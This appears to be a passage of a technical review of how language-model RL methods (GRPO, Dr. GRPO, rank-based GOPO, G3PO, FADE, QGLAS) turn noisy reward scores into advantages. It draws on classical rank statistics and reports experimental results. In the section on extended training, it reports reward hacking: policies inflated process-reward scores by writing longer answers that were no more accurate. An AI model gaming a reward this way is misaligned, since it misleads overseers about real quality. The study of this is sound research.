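The three positions differ on how much of a score gap reflects quality and how much is error. Random errors are the easiest to analyse. They raise some scores and lower others without favouring any kind of response. Statisticians showed in the 1950s that ranking loses little when errors are random. In training, how much is lost also depends on how similar the responses in a group are, and evaluators' errors are often not random.

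### How well score gaps predict the better response

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that their reward model was right more often on pairs with large gaps between its scores than on pairs with small ones. If the gaps were mostly noise, it would have been right about equally often on both. They trained the model on users' follow-up messages in real chatbot conversations, sorted into four levels of satisfaction, and tested it on pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark that specifies which response is better. The model chose correctly in 77 or 78 per cent of pairs, depending on its size. In the half of the pairs with gaps above 0.2, on a scale from 1 to 4, it was right 87 per cent of the time, so it must have been right a little under 70 per cent of the time in the other half.

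Peng and colleagues also used half of the data to fit a curve that converts a reward gap into a probability of being right, and checked the curve on the other half. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, an established reward model. This shows that gaps are informative after rescaling, but not that raw gaps follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Accuracy was also measured against the benchmark's labels, not the share of people who prefer a response.

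The order of scores is also unreliable. On a separate test of human preferences, the paper's ten reward models matched people's choices in only 59 to 65 per cent of pairs, although some of the mismatch is due to people's own inconsistency.

### What ranking costs in classical statistics

Efficiency compares how much data two methods need to be equally precise. A method with an efficiency of 0.5 relative to another needs twice as many observations.

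The classical problem is to detect a small shift between two sets of measurements that have the same random variation. The usual method compares their means. Wilcoxon's test instead ranks all the measurements together and adds up the ranks of one set. The median test only counts how many measurements in one set lie above the median of both sets combined. Mood (1954), in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, calculated that when the noise is normal, the rank test has an efficiency of 3/π (0.955) relative to comparing means, and the median test has an efficiency of 2/π (0.637). The sign test, which counts how many differences between paired measurements are positive, also has an efficiency of 2/π. The rank test therefore needs about 105 measurements to match a comparison of means that uses 100, and the sign test needs about 157.

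Other kinds of noise can't make ranks much worse. *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1956) proves that the efficiency of Wilcoxon's rank test relative to the t-test never falls below 0.864 for continuous noise, so ranks need at most about 116 measurements to match means computed from 100. (With a single set of measurements, the noise must also be symmetric.) *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π result"* (Hallin, Verdebout and Swan, 2013) notes that there is no upper limit on how much more efficient ranks can be than means.

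For noise centred on zero with density f and variance σ², the efficiency of ranks is 12σ²(∫f²)² and that of signs is 4σ²f(0)². The table applies these formulas to five kinds of noise. The last three have heavier tails than the normal distribution, so large errors are more common.

| Noise | Ranks | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Normal | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Normal, but 5% of errors have three times the usual spread | 1.20 | 0.83 |
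| Laplace (double exponential) | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom | 1.90 | 1.62 |

Ranks become more reliable than means even when only one error in twenty comes from a wider distribution. Language models acting as judges may well make errors of this kind. The judge that Patel and colleagues tested was very inconsistent on some responses, and mixing such responses with ones scored more consistently makes the errors heavy-tailed overall.

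The results for detecting a shift also hold for estimating its size. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate of the shift is the median of all differences between a measurement in one set and a measurement in the other. Hodges and Lehmann (1963), in *Estimates of Location Based on Rank Tests*, proved that such estimates are exactly as efficient as the rank tests they are derived from.

An estimate's breakdown point is the share of the data that can be arbitrarily wrong before the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong too. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single extreme value can move it any distance. The median has a breakdown point of 50 per cent, which is why some variants of GRPO use the median as a baseline. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate has a breakdown point of 29 per cent and loses little efficiency under normal noise.

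### From tests to advantages

A policy update solves much the same problem as these tests. In the earlier example of bold and cautious answers, the outcome depended on the sum of the bold answers' advantages. With Dr. GRPO, this sum is proportional to the difference between the two styles' mean scores. With even ranks, it is a rescaled version of Wilcoxon's statistic, and with signs around the median, it is a rescaled version of the median test's count.

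In a large group with normally distributed scores, the efficiencies follow from how closely ranks and signs track the scores. Let Z be a response's standardized score. The share of the group that scores below it is Φ(Z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is uniform between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is 1/√12. Integration by parts gives its covariance with Z:

E[Z · Φ(Z)] = E[φ(Z)] = ∫ φ(z)² dz = 1/(2√π)

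where φ is the normal density. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation between score and rank:

√12 / (2√π) = √(3/π) ≈ 0.977

The sign of Z has a standard deviation of 1, so its correlation with the score is simply

E[Z · sign(Z)] = E|Z| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798

The squares of these correlations are the efficiencies 3/π and 2/π. Multiplying the correlation by c also multiplies the ratio of the real effect to the random variation by c, so making up for a lower correlation takes 1/c² times as many responses.

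Training uses many small groups instead of one large one, and ranking then costs more, because a place among eight says less about a score than a place among thousands. If the noise is normal and has the same spread on every prompt, the efficiency of even ranks relative to Dr. GRPO is

(3/π) · G/(G + 1)

GRPO also loses some efficiency in small groups because its divisor varies by chance from group to group. The table shows efficiencies relative to Dr. GRPO for detecting a small difference between two styles.

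| Group size | GRPO | Even ranks | Signs, median baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

In groups of eight, training on ranks takes a modest 10 per cent or so more responses than GRPO to be equally reliable. If the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, ranks could easily need fewer responses than GRPO. Reducing scores to signs requires a much larger increase in responses than using ranks does.

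Ranks also don't have to be evenly spaced. Statisticians have long used ranks spaced like a normal sample, with wider steps at the top and bottom than in the middle. If the scores are normal, the correlation between these ranks and the scores approaches 1 as the group grows, so the loss approaches zero. Evenly spaced ranks are never more than 6/π, or 1.91, times as efficient as normally spaced ones, a result mentioned in the title of Hallin and colleagues' paper.

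### Errors that responses share

The classical theorems assume that errors are independent and the population stays fixed. They also assume that the two sets of scores have the same shape and differ only by a shift. The bold style breaks this last assumption because it has rare disasters, and it does better when styles are compared by rank, however large the sample.

An evaluator's errors aren't independent when it is biased. If a reward model adds 0.3 to the score of every bold answer, collecting more responses makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the 0.3. Using ranks doesn't remove the bias either, because the extra 0.3 moves bold answers up the order. Efficiency compares only random variation, so a highly efficient method can converge quickly on a wrong estimate.

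Reward models do have shared biases. *CHARM* (2025) scored responses from 24 language models with a reward model, calculated how often each model would beat each of the others, and compared these win rates with human preferences. The reward model overvalued some models' responses. A correction based on two models also improved agreement with people on two others, so the bias apparently extended beyond the first two models' writing.

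The population of responses also changes during training, because each update changes the policy. If the evaluator overrates an unusual kind of response, training can make that kind common. A breakdown point of 29 per cent offers no protection once most responses in the group are overrated in the same way.

### Groups of near-ties

Even when errors are random and independent, ranks do badly on groups whose responses are almost equally good. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 0.2 of the standard deviation of the evaluator's errors. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so the evaluator puts the pair in the wrong order with probability

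Φ(−0.2/√2) ≈ 0.44

If the two responses are ranked next to each other in a group of eight, GOPO still sets their advantages 0.57 apart, the same gap it gives any other adjacent pair. That gap favours the better response 56 per cent of the time and the worse one 44 per cent, so it helps slightly on average but adds a lot of noise.

The table compares two prompts with groups of eight. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on both. True quality has a standard deviation of 0.02 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. The last three rows give the root mean square of the advantages, a measure of their typical size.

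| | Near-ties | Clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Share of score variance due to error | 96% | 1% |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 44% | 3% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| GRPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even ranks | 1.31 | 1.31 |

GRPO and ranks give the two groups equal influence on the policy, although the scores in the group of near-ties are almost pure noise. Dr. GRPO gives the near-ties about a tenth of the weight of the clear differences. That is still too much, because a score gap of 0.1 corresponds on average to a true gap of only 0.004 among the near-ties, compared with 0.099 among the clear differences. A trainer who knew how large the errors were would shrink the near-ties' advantages much further.

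Whether Dr. GRPO does better here depends on the errors having the same spread on both prompts. Suppose instead that true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 on both, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on a difficult prompt and 0.1 on an easy one. Dr. GRPO's advantages would then be more than twice as large on the difficult prompt, where the scores are less reliable, and dividing by the scores' standard deviation would help.

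The meaning of a score gap seems to vary between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness, and plotted the scores against their ranks. The relationship differed between prompts, so the same score gap could separate two responses by many ranks on one prompt and by few on another. The plots don't show whether the true spread of quality differed between prompts or only the way the model scored the responses.

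### Tests of dividing by the standard deviation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removed GRPO's division when training with a noisy reward model, because the division enlarges the noise if the true differences are small, as it does for the near-ties above.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses per prompt, and compared three rewards. The first was the reward model's score alone. The second multiplied that score by the share of four-word sequences that appeared in no other response in the group. The third, their own method, DARLING, multiplied it by how many of the other responses differed in meaning. The table shows results with the division and then without it. The first two columns are win rates in per cent, and the last is the number of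 answers to the same prompt that differ in substance.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Score × unusual wording | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| DARLING | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results, and the one decline was well within the margin of error. On mathematics problems with an exact right-or-wrong check, the division made little difference, as expected from the argument about noise.

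The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Li and colleagues didn't vary the amount of noise, and they didn't control for the change in average update size that comes from removing the division. They also didn't test ranks. But ranks give every group equal weight too, so replacing GRPO's advantages with ranks would keep the feature that seems to have caused the harm.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive a lower limit on the noise in GRPO's update for one prompt. If V is the variance of the prompt's scores and σ² the part of it that comes from noise, the expected squared error of the update is at least

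(1/G) · (σ²/V) · E‖∇ log π(y | x)‖²

They conclude that the noise grows in proportion to 1/V as the scores get closer together. This is correct if σ² stays the same, but V includes σ², so the ratio σ²/V can't exceed 1 and the noise floor can't grow without limit. The ratio is the share of the variance that is noise, which was 0.96 for the near-ties above and 0.01 for the clear differences. The theorem therefore puts the noise floor about 97 times higher for the near-ties than for the clear differences.

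Wang and colleagues also sorted prompts from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, by how much the rewards varied between attempts, and trained a separate model on each quarter. The model trained on the quarter with the most variation solved 21.1 per cent of puzzles. The others solved 19.5, 10.7 and 11.0 per cent, in order of decreasing variation. This shows that low-variance prompts are less useful, but it doesn't test noise amplification, because the rules of Sokoban determine the reward exactly and there are no evaluator errors to amplify.

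Filtering out low-variance prompts is a crude way of giving near-ties less weight. It helped in most of the experiments, but only while the variation in rewards came mainly from the quality of the attempts. In FrozenLake, a navigation game, filtering kept a clear lead when the character's moves were up to 50 per cent random. It lost that lead at 80 to 100 per cent, because luck then made the rewards vary even when the decisions were equally good.

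Their results also give a reason to be cautious about dropping the division. Dr. GRPO's best success rate equalled GRPO's on Sokoban and on a set of mathematics questions, and was slightly higher on a number puzzle. On FrozenLake, however, it reached only 23.2 per cent, compared with 70.9 for GRPO. This may be because FrozenLake gives a reward only for reaching the goal, and GRPO's division gives rare successes more weight. The division may therefore be valuable when the reward is exact and success is rare, even if it is wasteful on near-ties from a noisy reward model.

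### From grades to pass or fail

Ranks at least preserve the order of the scores. Converting a graded reward to pass or fail loses much of the order too, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, give a formula for how much. Their work concerns image generators. They break a prompt into K requirements, such as an object's colour or position. The graded reward is the share of requirements that an image meets, while the pass-or-fail reward is 1 only if it meets all of them. Let q_k be the share of images that meet exactly k requirements. When two images meet different numbers of requirements, the chance that the pass-or-fail reward puts them in the right order is

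2 · q_K · (1 − q_K) / (1 − Σ q_k²)

Suppose a prompt has four requirements and the shares of images meeting 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of them are 10, 20, 30, 30 and 10 per cent. The pass-or-fail reward orders only 24 per cent of unequal pairs correctly. It ties the other 76 per cent, which the formula counts as failures, and puts none in the wrong order. Breaking the ties at random would raise the figure to 62 per cent.

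The loss shrinks as the generator improves. If half of the images meet all four requirements and the rest are spread evenly over the lower grades, the all-or-nothing reward orders 73 per cent of unequal pairs correctly. If nine in ten meet all four, it orders 96 per cent correctly. Grades therefore help most early in training or on difficult prompts, where few responses pass. The formula assumes that the evaluator checks every requirement without error, so the graded reward and ranks based on it would order every unequal pair correctly.

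Liu and colleagues trained two image generators separately on pass-or-fail rewards and on graded rewards, then tested them on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the objects, colours and positions in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.66 before training, 0.68 after training on pass or fail, and 0.77 after training on grades. FLUX.1 scored 0.68, 0.70 and 0.79. The two kinds of reward came from separately trained evaluators. The graded evaluator was slightly more accurate on a benchmark of visual judgment, at 68.4 per cent against 67.2, so the finer grades may not account for the whole gain.

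## Whether ranks make training steadier

Reducing rewards to a few values is an old way to stabilize reinforcement learning. In 2013, researchers at DeepMind did this to train the same kind of network on several video games, and later work on those games tested whether the reduction was necessary. Optimization methods that use ranks are even older. These precedents help separate the effect of ranks on stability from the effect of a common scale, which GRPO already provides by dividing by the standard deviation.

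### Clipped rewards in Atari games

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced deep Q-networks, which predict how much future reward each possible move will bring. Larger prediction errors cause larger training updates, and scores differ enormously between games, so a learning rate that suits one game can be far too high or too low for another. During training, Mnih and colleagues therefore kept only the sign of each reward, setting positive rewards to 1 and negative rewards to −1 and leaving zeros alone. One learning rate then worked for all seven games they tried, and the networks beat earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

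Mnih and colleagues warned that clipping rewards left their agent unable to tell large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but clipping reduces this to 1, the same as for a pellet. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) adds that rewards of 1 and 1,000 may come from very different situations, so clipping also hides part of the game's state. The agent learns to collect as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), this happens to suit the design of many Atari games, which is why overall results were still good.

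### Rescaling rewards instead of clipping them

A few years later, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) removed the clipping in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the values the network has to predict, and uses them to standardize those values for training. Whenever either changes, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer so that the network's predictions in points stay the same.

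Standardizing also limits the effect of a sudden large value. If each new value gets weight w in the running statistics, no standardized value can exceed √((1 − w)/w). With w = 1/G, the limit is √(G − 1), the same as GRPO's for a group of G responses.

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical size of the gradient on each of 57 games. For 95 per cent of the games, these sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipped rewards and less than two with Pop-Art. Pop-Art therefore made updates more uniform than clipping did, even though it preserves reward magnitudes and clipping discards them. Clipping equalizes the size of rewards but not how often a game gives them, which may explain why it narrowed the range less.

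Keeping reward magnitudes also changed what the agents pursued. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, it rushed to destroy a valuable mothership and scored lower than the agent trained on clipped rewards, which shot at anything that moved. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was 0.4 percentage points, but the mean was 34 because scores on a few games improved greatly.

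A single agent learning all 57 games needs a common reward scale even more. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), an agent that used Pop-Art to rescale its learning targets reached a median of 110 per cent of human performance with clipped rewards and 101 per cent without clipping. A baseline agent without Pop-Art reached about 60 per cent with clipping and close to 0 without it. Rescaling improved performance more than clipping did, and clipping helped only a little once rescaling was in place.

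Rescaling doesn't solve every problem of scale. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested an actor-critic method on Catch, a simple game, with and without a rescaling technique called Pop-Art. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 cut the score without Pop-Art from 0.99 to almost zero, and adding Pop-Art restored it to just under 1. When the rewards were a thousandth of their normal size, the method failed both with and without Pop-Art.

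Both clipping and Pop-Art stabilize a network that predicts future reward, like the PPO critic that PAR helped. GRPO has no such network. These results therefore support putting rewards on a common scale more than they support discarding the spacing between them.

### Ranks in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are a closer precedent for GOPO. In each round, the trainer makes n copies of a policy, adds random noise εᵢ to each copy's parameters, and measures the total reward Fᵢ that the copy earns. The parameters then move by

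(α / nσ) · Σ Fᵢ · εᵢ

where α is the learning rate and σ the size of the noise. This resembles the policy gradient, with F in place of the advantage and ε in place of the direction that makes a response more likely. A single extreme F can dominate the sum in the same way.

*Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that extreme rewards can make the search settle too early or become numerically unstable. To address this, it transforms the rewards while preserving their order, and transformations based on ranks worked best. The transformation used in its experiments gives every candidate in the bottom half a value of zero, so only the order of the top half matters.

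In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) also replaced rewards with ranks. They say this removes the influence of outliers and makes the search less likely to get stuck early at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. With 1,440 parallel workers, their method taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under 10 minutes. An hour of training with it gave better results than a day with A3C, a standard policy-gradient method, on 23 Atari games and worse results on 28. On most games, it needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C. The experiments tested the whole method, so they don't show how much the ranks contributed.

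The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also adapts the shape of the noise it adds. It behaves the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the objective, as *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Low Effective Dimensionality* (2024) explains. Settings that work for one objective therefore work for every such transformation of it. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial, recommends invariance as a basic design criterion for any search algorithm.

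This invariance does little harm when the aim is to find the highest point of a fixed function, because an increasing transformation doesn't move that point. It can do more harm when the aim is a high average over chance outcomes or many prompts, as in the earlier example of bold answers with rare disasters. Language-model training aims for a high average, so the success of CMA-ES doesn't show that ranks are harmless there.

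### Extreme updates and noisy updates

Choi and colleagues claim that ranks make training more stable. This could mean that no single response can dominate an update, or that updates computed from different samples of responses differ less. GOPO does limit the influence of any single response, but at the group size used in its experiments, its updates differ more from sample to sample.

The earlier group of eight responses, with seven scores from 1.0 to 1.6 and one of 9.0, illustrates both effects. According to the noise theorem in the GOPO paper, each response contributes noise in proportion to its squared advantage. The response scored 9.0 contributes 87 per cent of the noise under GRPO and 29 per cent under GOPO. However, the total noise is 1.71 times as large under GOPO, because most of the other responses have much larger advantages. Many versions of GRPO divide by the sample standard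 deviation, which is slightly larger than the population standard deviation. With that divisor, the formulas in *G3PO* give GOPO 1.96 times the noise variance of GRPO.

Ranks don't always give the tighter bound on a single advantage either. GRPO's limit is √(G − 1) for groups of size G, and GOPO's is 2. GRPO's limit is therefore lower in groups of four, the two are equal in groups of five, and GOPO's is lower only in larger groups.

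Larger advantages add noise to the update but also enlarge its useful part, so the extra noise need not slow learning. The ratio of noise to signal matters more than the amount of noise. In the efficiency calculations for groups of eight, ranks have a slightly worse ratio than GRPO when the evaluator's errors are normally distributed, but can have a better one when large errors are common.

### Larger advantages under Adam

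GOPO's advantages are typically 1.31 times as large as GRPO's in groups of eight, which Choi and colleagues link to its faster drift from the reference model. For a small step with learning rate η along a gradient g, they approximate the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one as

(η²/2) · gᵀFg

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy is to changes in its parameters. Multiplying g by 1.31 would multiply this divergence by 1.71.

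That argument applies to plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size:

step = η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant. If every gradient becomes 1.31 times as large, m and √v grow by the same factor, which cancels almost completely.

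The factor doesn't cancel completely if the loss includes a KL penalty. Let g be the part of the gradient that comes from the advantages and k the gradient of the KL divergence. Multiplying the advantages by c gives

c · g − β · k = c · (g − (β/c) · k)

Adam cancels the factor c outside the bracket but not the one inside. GRPO with advantages 1.31 times as large therefore behaves like GRPO with a KL penalty about 24 per cent weaker. A penalty coefficient of 0.001, for example, would act like one of 0.00076.

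Gradient clipping can also make the factor matter. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length before Adam uses it, and larger advantages push more gradients over that length. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the factor cancels unless clipping shortens some gradients but not others.

Choi and colleagues report a learning rate of one millionth and ten warm-up steps, but neither the optimizer nor the strength of the KL penalty. Without those details, or a GRPO run with enlarged advantages, it is hard to tell how much of GOPO's faster progress comes from the size of its advantages. If they used Adam and a weak penalty, size probably explains little of it, and the different spacing of the advantages must explain most of it. Niu and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence for the effect of spacing, since their ranks had the same mean square as GRPO's advantages and still gained about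 one point on writing tasks.

Adam is much less effective against an occasional spike than against a constant factor. Suppose each new squared gradient gets a weight of 0.001 in v, a common setting. A gradient five times the usual size then contributes about 4.9 times as much to the next step as an ordinary one, because one gradient barely changes v. In a small regression test, van Hasselt and colleagues gave a network a target 64 times the usual maximum once in every 1,000 samples. An optimizer that rescales gradients much as Adam does performed about as well as plain gradient descent, while Pop-Art did much better. Limiting extreme rewards before they reach the optimizer can therefore help even with Adam.

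### An independent comparison in mathematics

*G3PO*, a paper from IBM Research and Dublin City University, compares GOPO with GRPO independently of GOPO's developers. Each run trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for one pass over the MATH dataset, with eight responses per problem, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and a KL penalty of 0.001. One reward came from an automatic check of the final answer, and another from a process reward model, which scores the reasoning steps as well as the result. All runs also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 28.0 before this training.

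| Reward | Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model only | GRPO | 36.4 |
| Process reward model only | GOPO | 37.1 |
| Automatic check only | GRPO | 37.4 |
| Automatic check only | GOPO | 36.0 |
| Both, with the check weighted 0.2 | GRPO | 36.0 |
| Both, weighted equally | GRPO | 37.5 |
| Both, with the check weighted 0.8 | GRPO | 39.5 |
| Both, normalized separately | GDPO | 37.6 |
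| Both, correctness first | G3PO | 42.1 |

The first four rows fit the case for ranks, which did better with learned scores and worse with an automatic check. But the differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run. With the process reward model, GOPO was ahead by up to 2.7 points on six benchmarks but 4 points behind on the seventh. With the automatic check, GRPO was ahead on all seven.

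The GOPO formula doesn't specify how to treat ties, and their treatment may explain part of GOPO's loss with the automatic check. Breaking ties at random would add noise that averaging the tied ranks avoids.

Results on medical tasks are harder to interpret. On multiple-choice questions, GOPO's policy often gave unusable or inconclusive answers. On 2,242 open-ended medical prompts, it met 19.1 per cent of the weighted criteria, against 45.4 per cent for GRPO. But GOPO learned from the process reward model and GRPO from the automatic check, so the failure could be due to the evaluator rather than to ranking.

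### Ranking by correctness first

G3PO, the paper's own method, ranks every right answer above every wrong one, then uses the process reward model's scores to order the answers within each group. Tied answers within a group share the average of their ranks, and GOPO's formula converts the ranks into advantages. In one example with six responses, a wrong answer has the highest score from the process reward model. GOPO would give it an advantage of 2, but G3PO ranks it fourth, behind three right answers, and gives it an advantage of −0.4.

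*G3PO* attributes the method's lead to this strict priority for correctness. If the process reward model's scores lie between 0 and 1, however, giving the correctness check a weight of 0.8 also rewards every right answer more than every wrong one. That run still scored 2.6 points lower, so the priority can't be the whole explanation.

G3PO distinguishes more sharply between correct answers than GRPO with the 0.8 weighting does. Suppose four of eight answers are right, with process scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the four wrong answers have scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. GRPO gives the right answers nearly equal advantages, from 0.93 to 1.07, while G3PO spreads them from 0.29 to 2.00. Ranks therefore give the process reward model much more influence over which right answers the policy learns from. This may explain G3PO's lead, though a single run per method can't rule out chance.

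A strict order also has a weakness that *G3PO* acknowledges. If the automatic check wrongly rejects a right answer, a good process score can't lift that answer above any accepted one. Under a weighted sum, the process score could partly make up for the mistake.

### Gradient size and drift

G3PO's gradients were slightly larger than GRPO's but varied much less in size. Before clipping, the median gradient length was 0.27 for G3PO and 0.22 for GRPO. G3PO's gradient length never exceeded twice its median, while GRPO's did on 7 per cent of steps and peaked at almost five times its median. GRPO's reward on the training problems also oscillated more.

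This is good evidence that the method avoids extreme updates, but the limit on single advantages probably isn't the main reason. With eight responses and the sample standard deviation, GRPO's largest possible advantage is 2.47, only 24 per cent above G3PO's limit of 2. The two methods also used different rewards. In the main runs GRPO learned only from the automatic check, so groups that were all right or all wrong contributed nothing, and the size of its update depended on how many mixed groups were in the batch. G3PO could use process scores to rank responses in every group. Gradient lengths for GOPO would have helped to separate these explanations, but *G3PO* doesn't report them.

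At the end of training, the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.016 for G3PO, 0.018 for GRPO and 0.024 for GOPO. G3PO and GOPO use the same formula, so their advantages are about the same size, yet G3PO drifted least and GOPO most. The size of the advantages alone evidently doesn't determine how far a policy moves, as one would expect under AdamW with a weak KL penalty, and the evaluator that supplies the ranking seems to matter more.

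The paper also reports training on MATH for three times the usual length, with GRPO using the equally weighted sum of both rewards. The table gives figures after the usual length and after the extended run.

| Measure | GRPO | G3PO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.4% → 74.8% | 78.1% → 77.6% |
| Process reward model's score | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.77 |
| Average length in tokens | 410 → 981 | 395 → 740 |

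Both policies learned to raise their process reward scores by writing longer answers that were no more accurate. G3PO lost less accuracy, as its design would suggest, because a high process score can't rank a wrong answer above a right one. The extended test didn't include GOPO, so it provides little evidence about whether ranks help when correctness doesn't take priority.

### Positive and negative gradient mass

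When rewards are simply right or wrong, there is no spacing between scores to preserve. What remains is how strongly to push up successes, how strongly to push down failures, and how to divide the effort among prompts. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, describe these choices with two quantities. Let p be the share of a prompt's responses that are right and q = 1 − p the share that are wrong. If each right answer has an advantage of w₊ and each wrong one −w₋, then

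positive mass = w₊ · p and negative mass = w₋ · q

The table applies this to several methods. The row for ranks follows from their equivalence to Dr. GRPO when ties share an average rank.

| Method | Positive mass | Negative mass |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | pq | pq |
| GRPO | √(pq) | √(pq) |
| Even ranks, group of eight | (16/7) · pq | (16/7) · pq |
| Median baseline, not rescaled | p if p ≤ ½, otherwise 0 | q if p > ½, otherwise 0 |
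| Fixed baseline C | (1 − C) · p | C · q |

In theory, changing the baseline doesn't alter the expected update, so unequal masses should do no harm. Decugis and colleagues explain that they matter in practice because of how Adam scales updates. Lowering the probability of a sampled token slightly raises the logits of all the others, including thousands that the model almost never uses. These side effects cancel when a group's advantages sum to zero. Otherwise, they leave a tiny push on every unsampled token's logit. That push is negligible under plain gradient descent, but Adam rescales it until each of these logits moves by about the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of the sum.

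The experiments changed the balance between successes and failures by dividing all negative advantages by a constant. When successes carried more weight, the policy's entropy collapsed, meaning that the policy concentrated on a few ways of writing an answer. When failures carried more weight, entropy rose. The rise helped policies that had become too narrow, but too large a rise undid what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model benefited from putting more weight on failures than the 32-billion-parameter model did.

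Evenly spaced ranks are no better than GRPO or Dr. GRPO here, because all three give every group advantages that sum to zero. Some other remedies for noisy rewards upset this balance. With a median baseline, training only makes successes more likely on hard prompts and only makes failures less likely on easy ones. The pass mark in CoRPO gives failures more weight on hard prompts, which should raise entropy. That fits Garg and colleagues' suggestion that their method keeps the policy exploring for longer.

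The table also shows which prompts influence training most. Dr. GRPO's mass is greatest when half the responses are right, and ranks share this pattern on pass-or-fail tasks. In Decugis and colleagues' experiments on repairing software, Dr. GRPO improved the model more on problems it already solved fairly often than on the hardest ones. After training, extra attempts at a problem helped less. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k to the power −b, and b dropped from 0.39 to 0.34. With MaxRL, which gives hard problems more weight, b dropped only to 0.37.

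The paper's own method, FADE, adjusts both choices during training. It concentrates on problems whose success rate is near the current average, and gives failures more weight only when entropy falls below a target. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, FADE did better than the best fixed schemes at every number of attempts tested.

### Signs that reverse under graded rewards

Graded rewards make the sign of an advantage easier to flip, because many responses score close to the group's average and a small adjustment can move them across it. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies adjustments that favour short responses. If a response scores 0.02 above the average and gets no bonus for brevity, but bonuses for other responses raise the average by 0.05, its advantage turns negative.

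One such adjustment, GR³, reversed 11.7 per cent of signs when applied to stored responses with graded rewards, and 0.3 per cent when the rewards for the same responses were converted to two values. The rate with graded rewards ranged from 5.1 per cent for a learned reward model to 18.6 per cent for a judge that used a list of criteria.

Weng and colleagues tested whether the reversals did damage by training Qwen3-4B with GR³ and correcting only the advantages whose signs had changed. The table shows how much of the quality gain from ordinary reinforcement learning each version kept. All versions shortened responses by 31 to 33 per cent.

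| Method | Quality gain kept |
|---|---|
| GR³, uncorrected | 75.5% |
| Reversed advantages replaced by the original ones | 80.0% |
| Only the sign corrected | 83.6% |
| Reversed advantages set to zero | 86.8% |
| QGLAS | 102.0% |

Correcting the signs helped, but setting the affected advantages to zero helped more. Responses with rewards so close to the average may contain too little information to justify making them more or less likely. Evenly spaced ranks would instead give many of them substantial advantages.

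QGLAS, the method Weng and colleagues propose, first computes advantages from quality alone. It then adds a bonus only to shorter responses whose advantage is already positive, so no advantage changes sign. The bonus is smaller when the favoured responses differ clearly in quality. With a constant bonus, the method still preserved every sign but kept only 82.0 per cent of the gain. The other 18.0 per cent therefore came from using the gaps between scores to set the size of the bonus, and ranks would have removed those gaps.

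## What preference optimization shows

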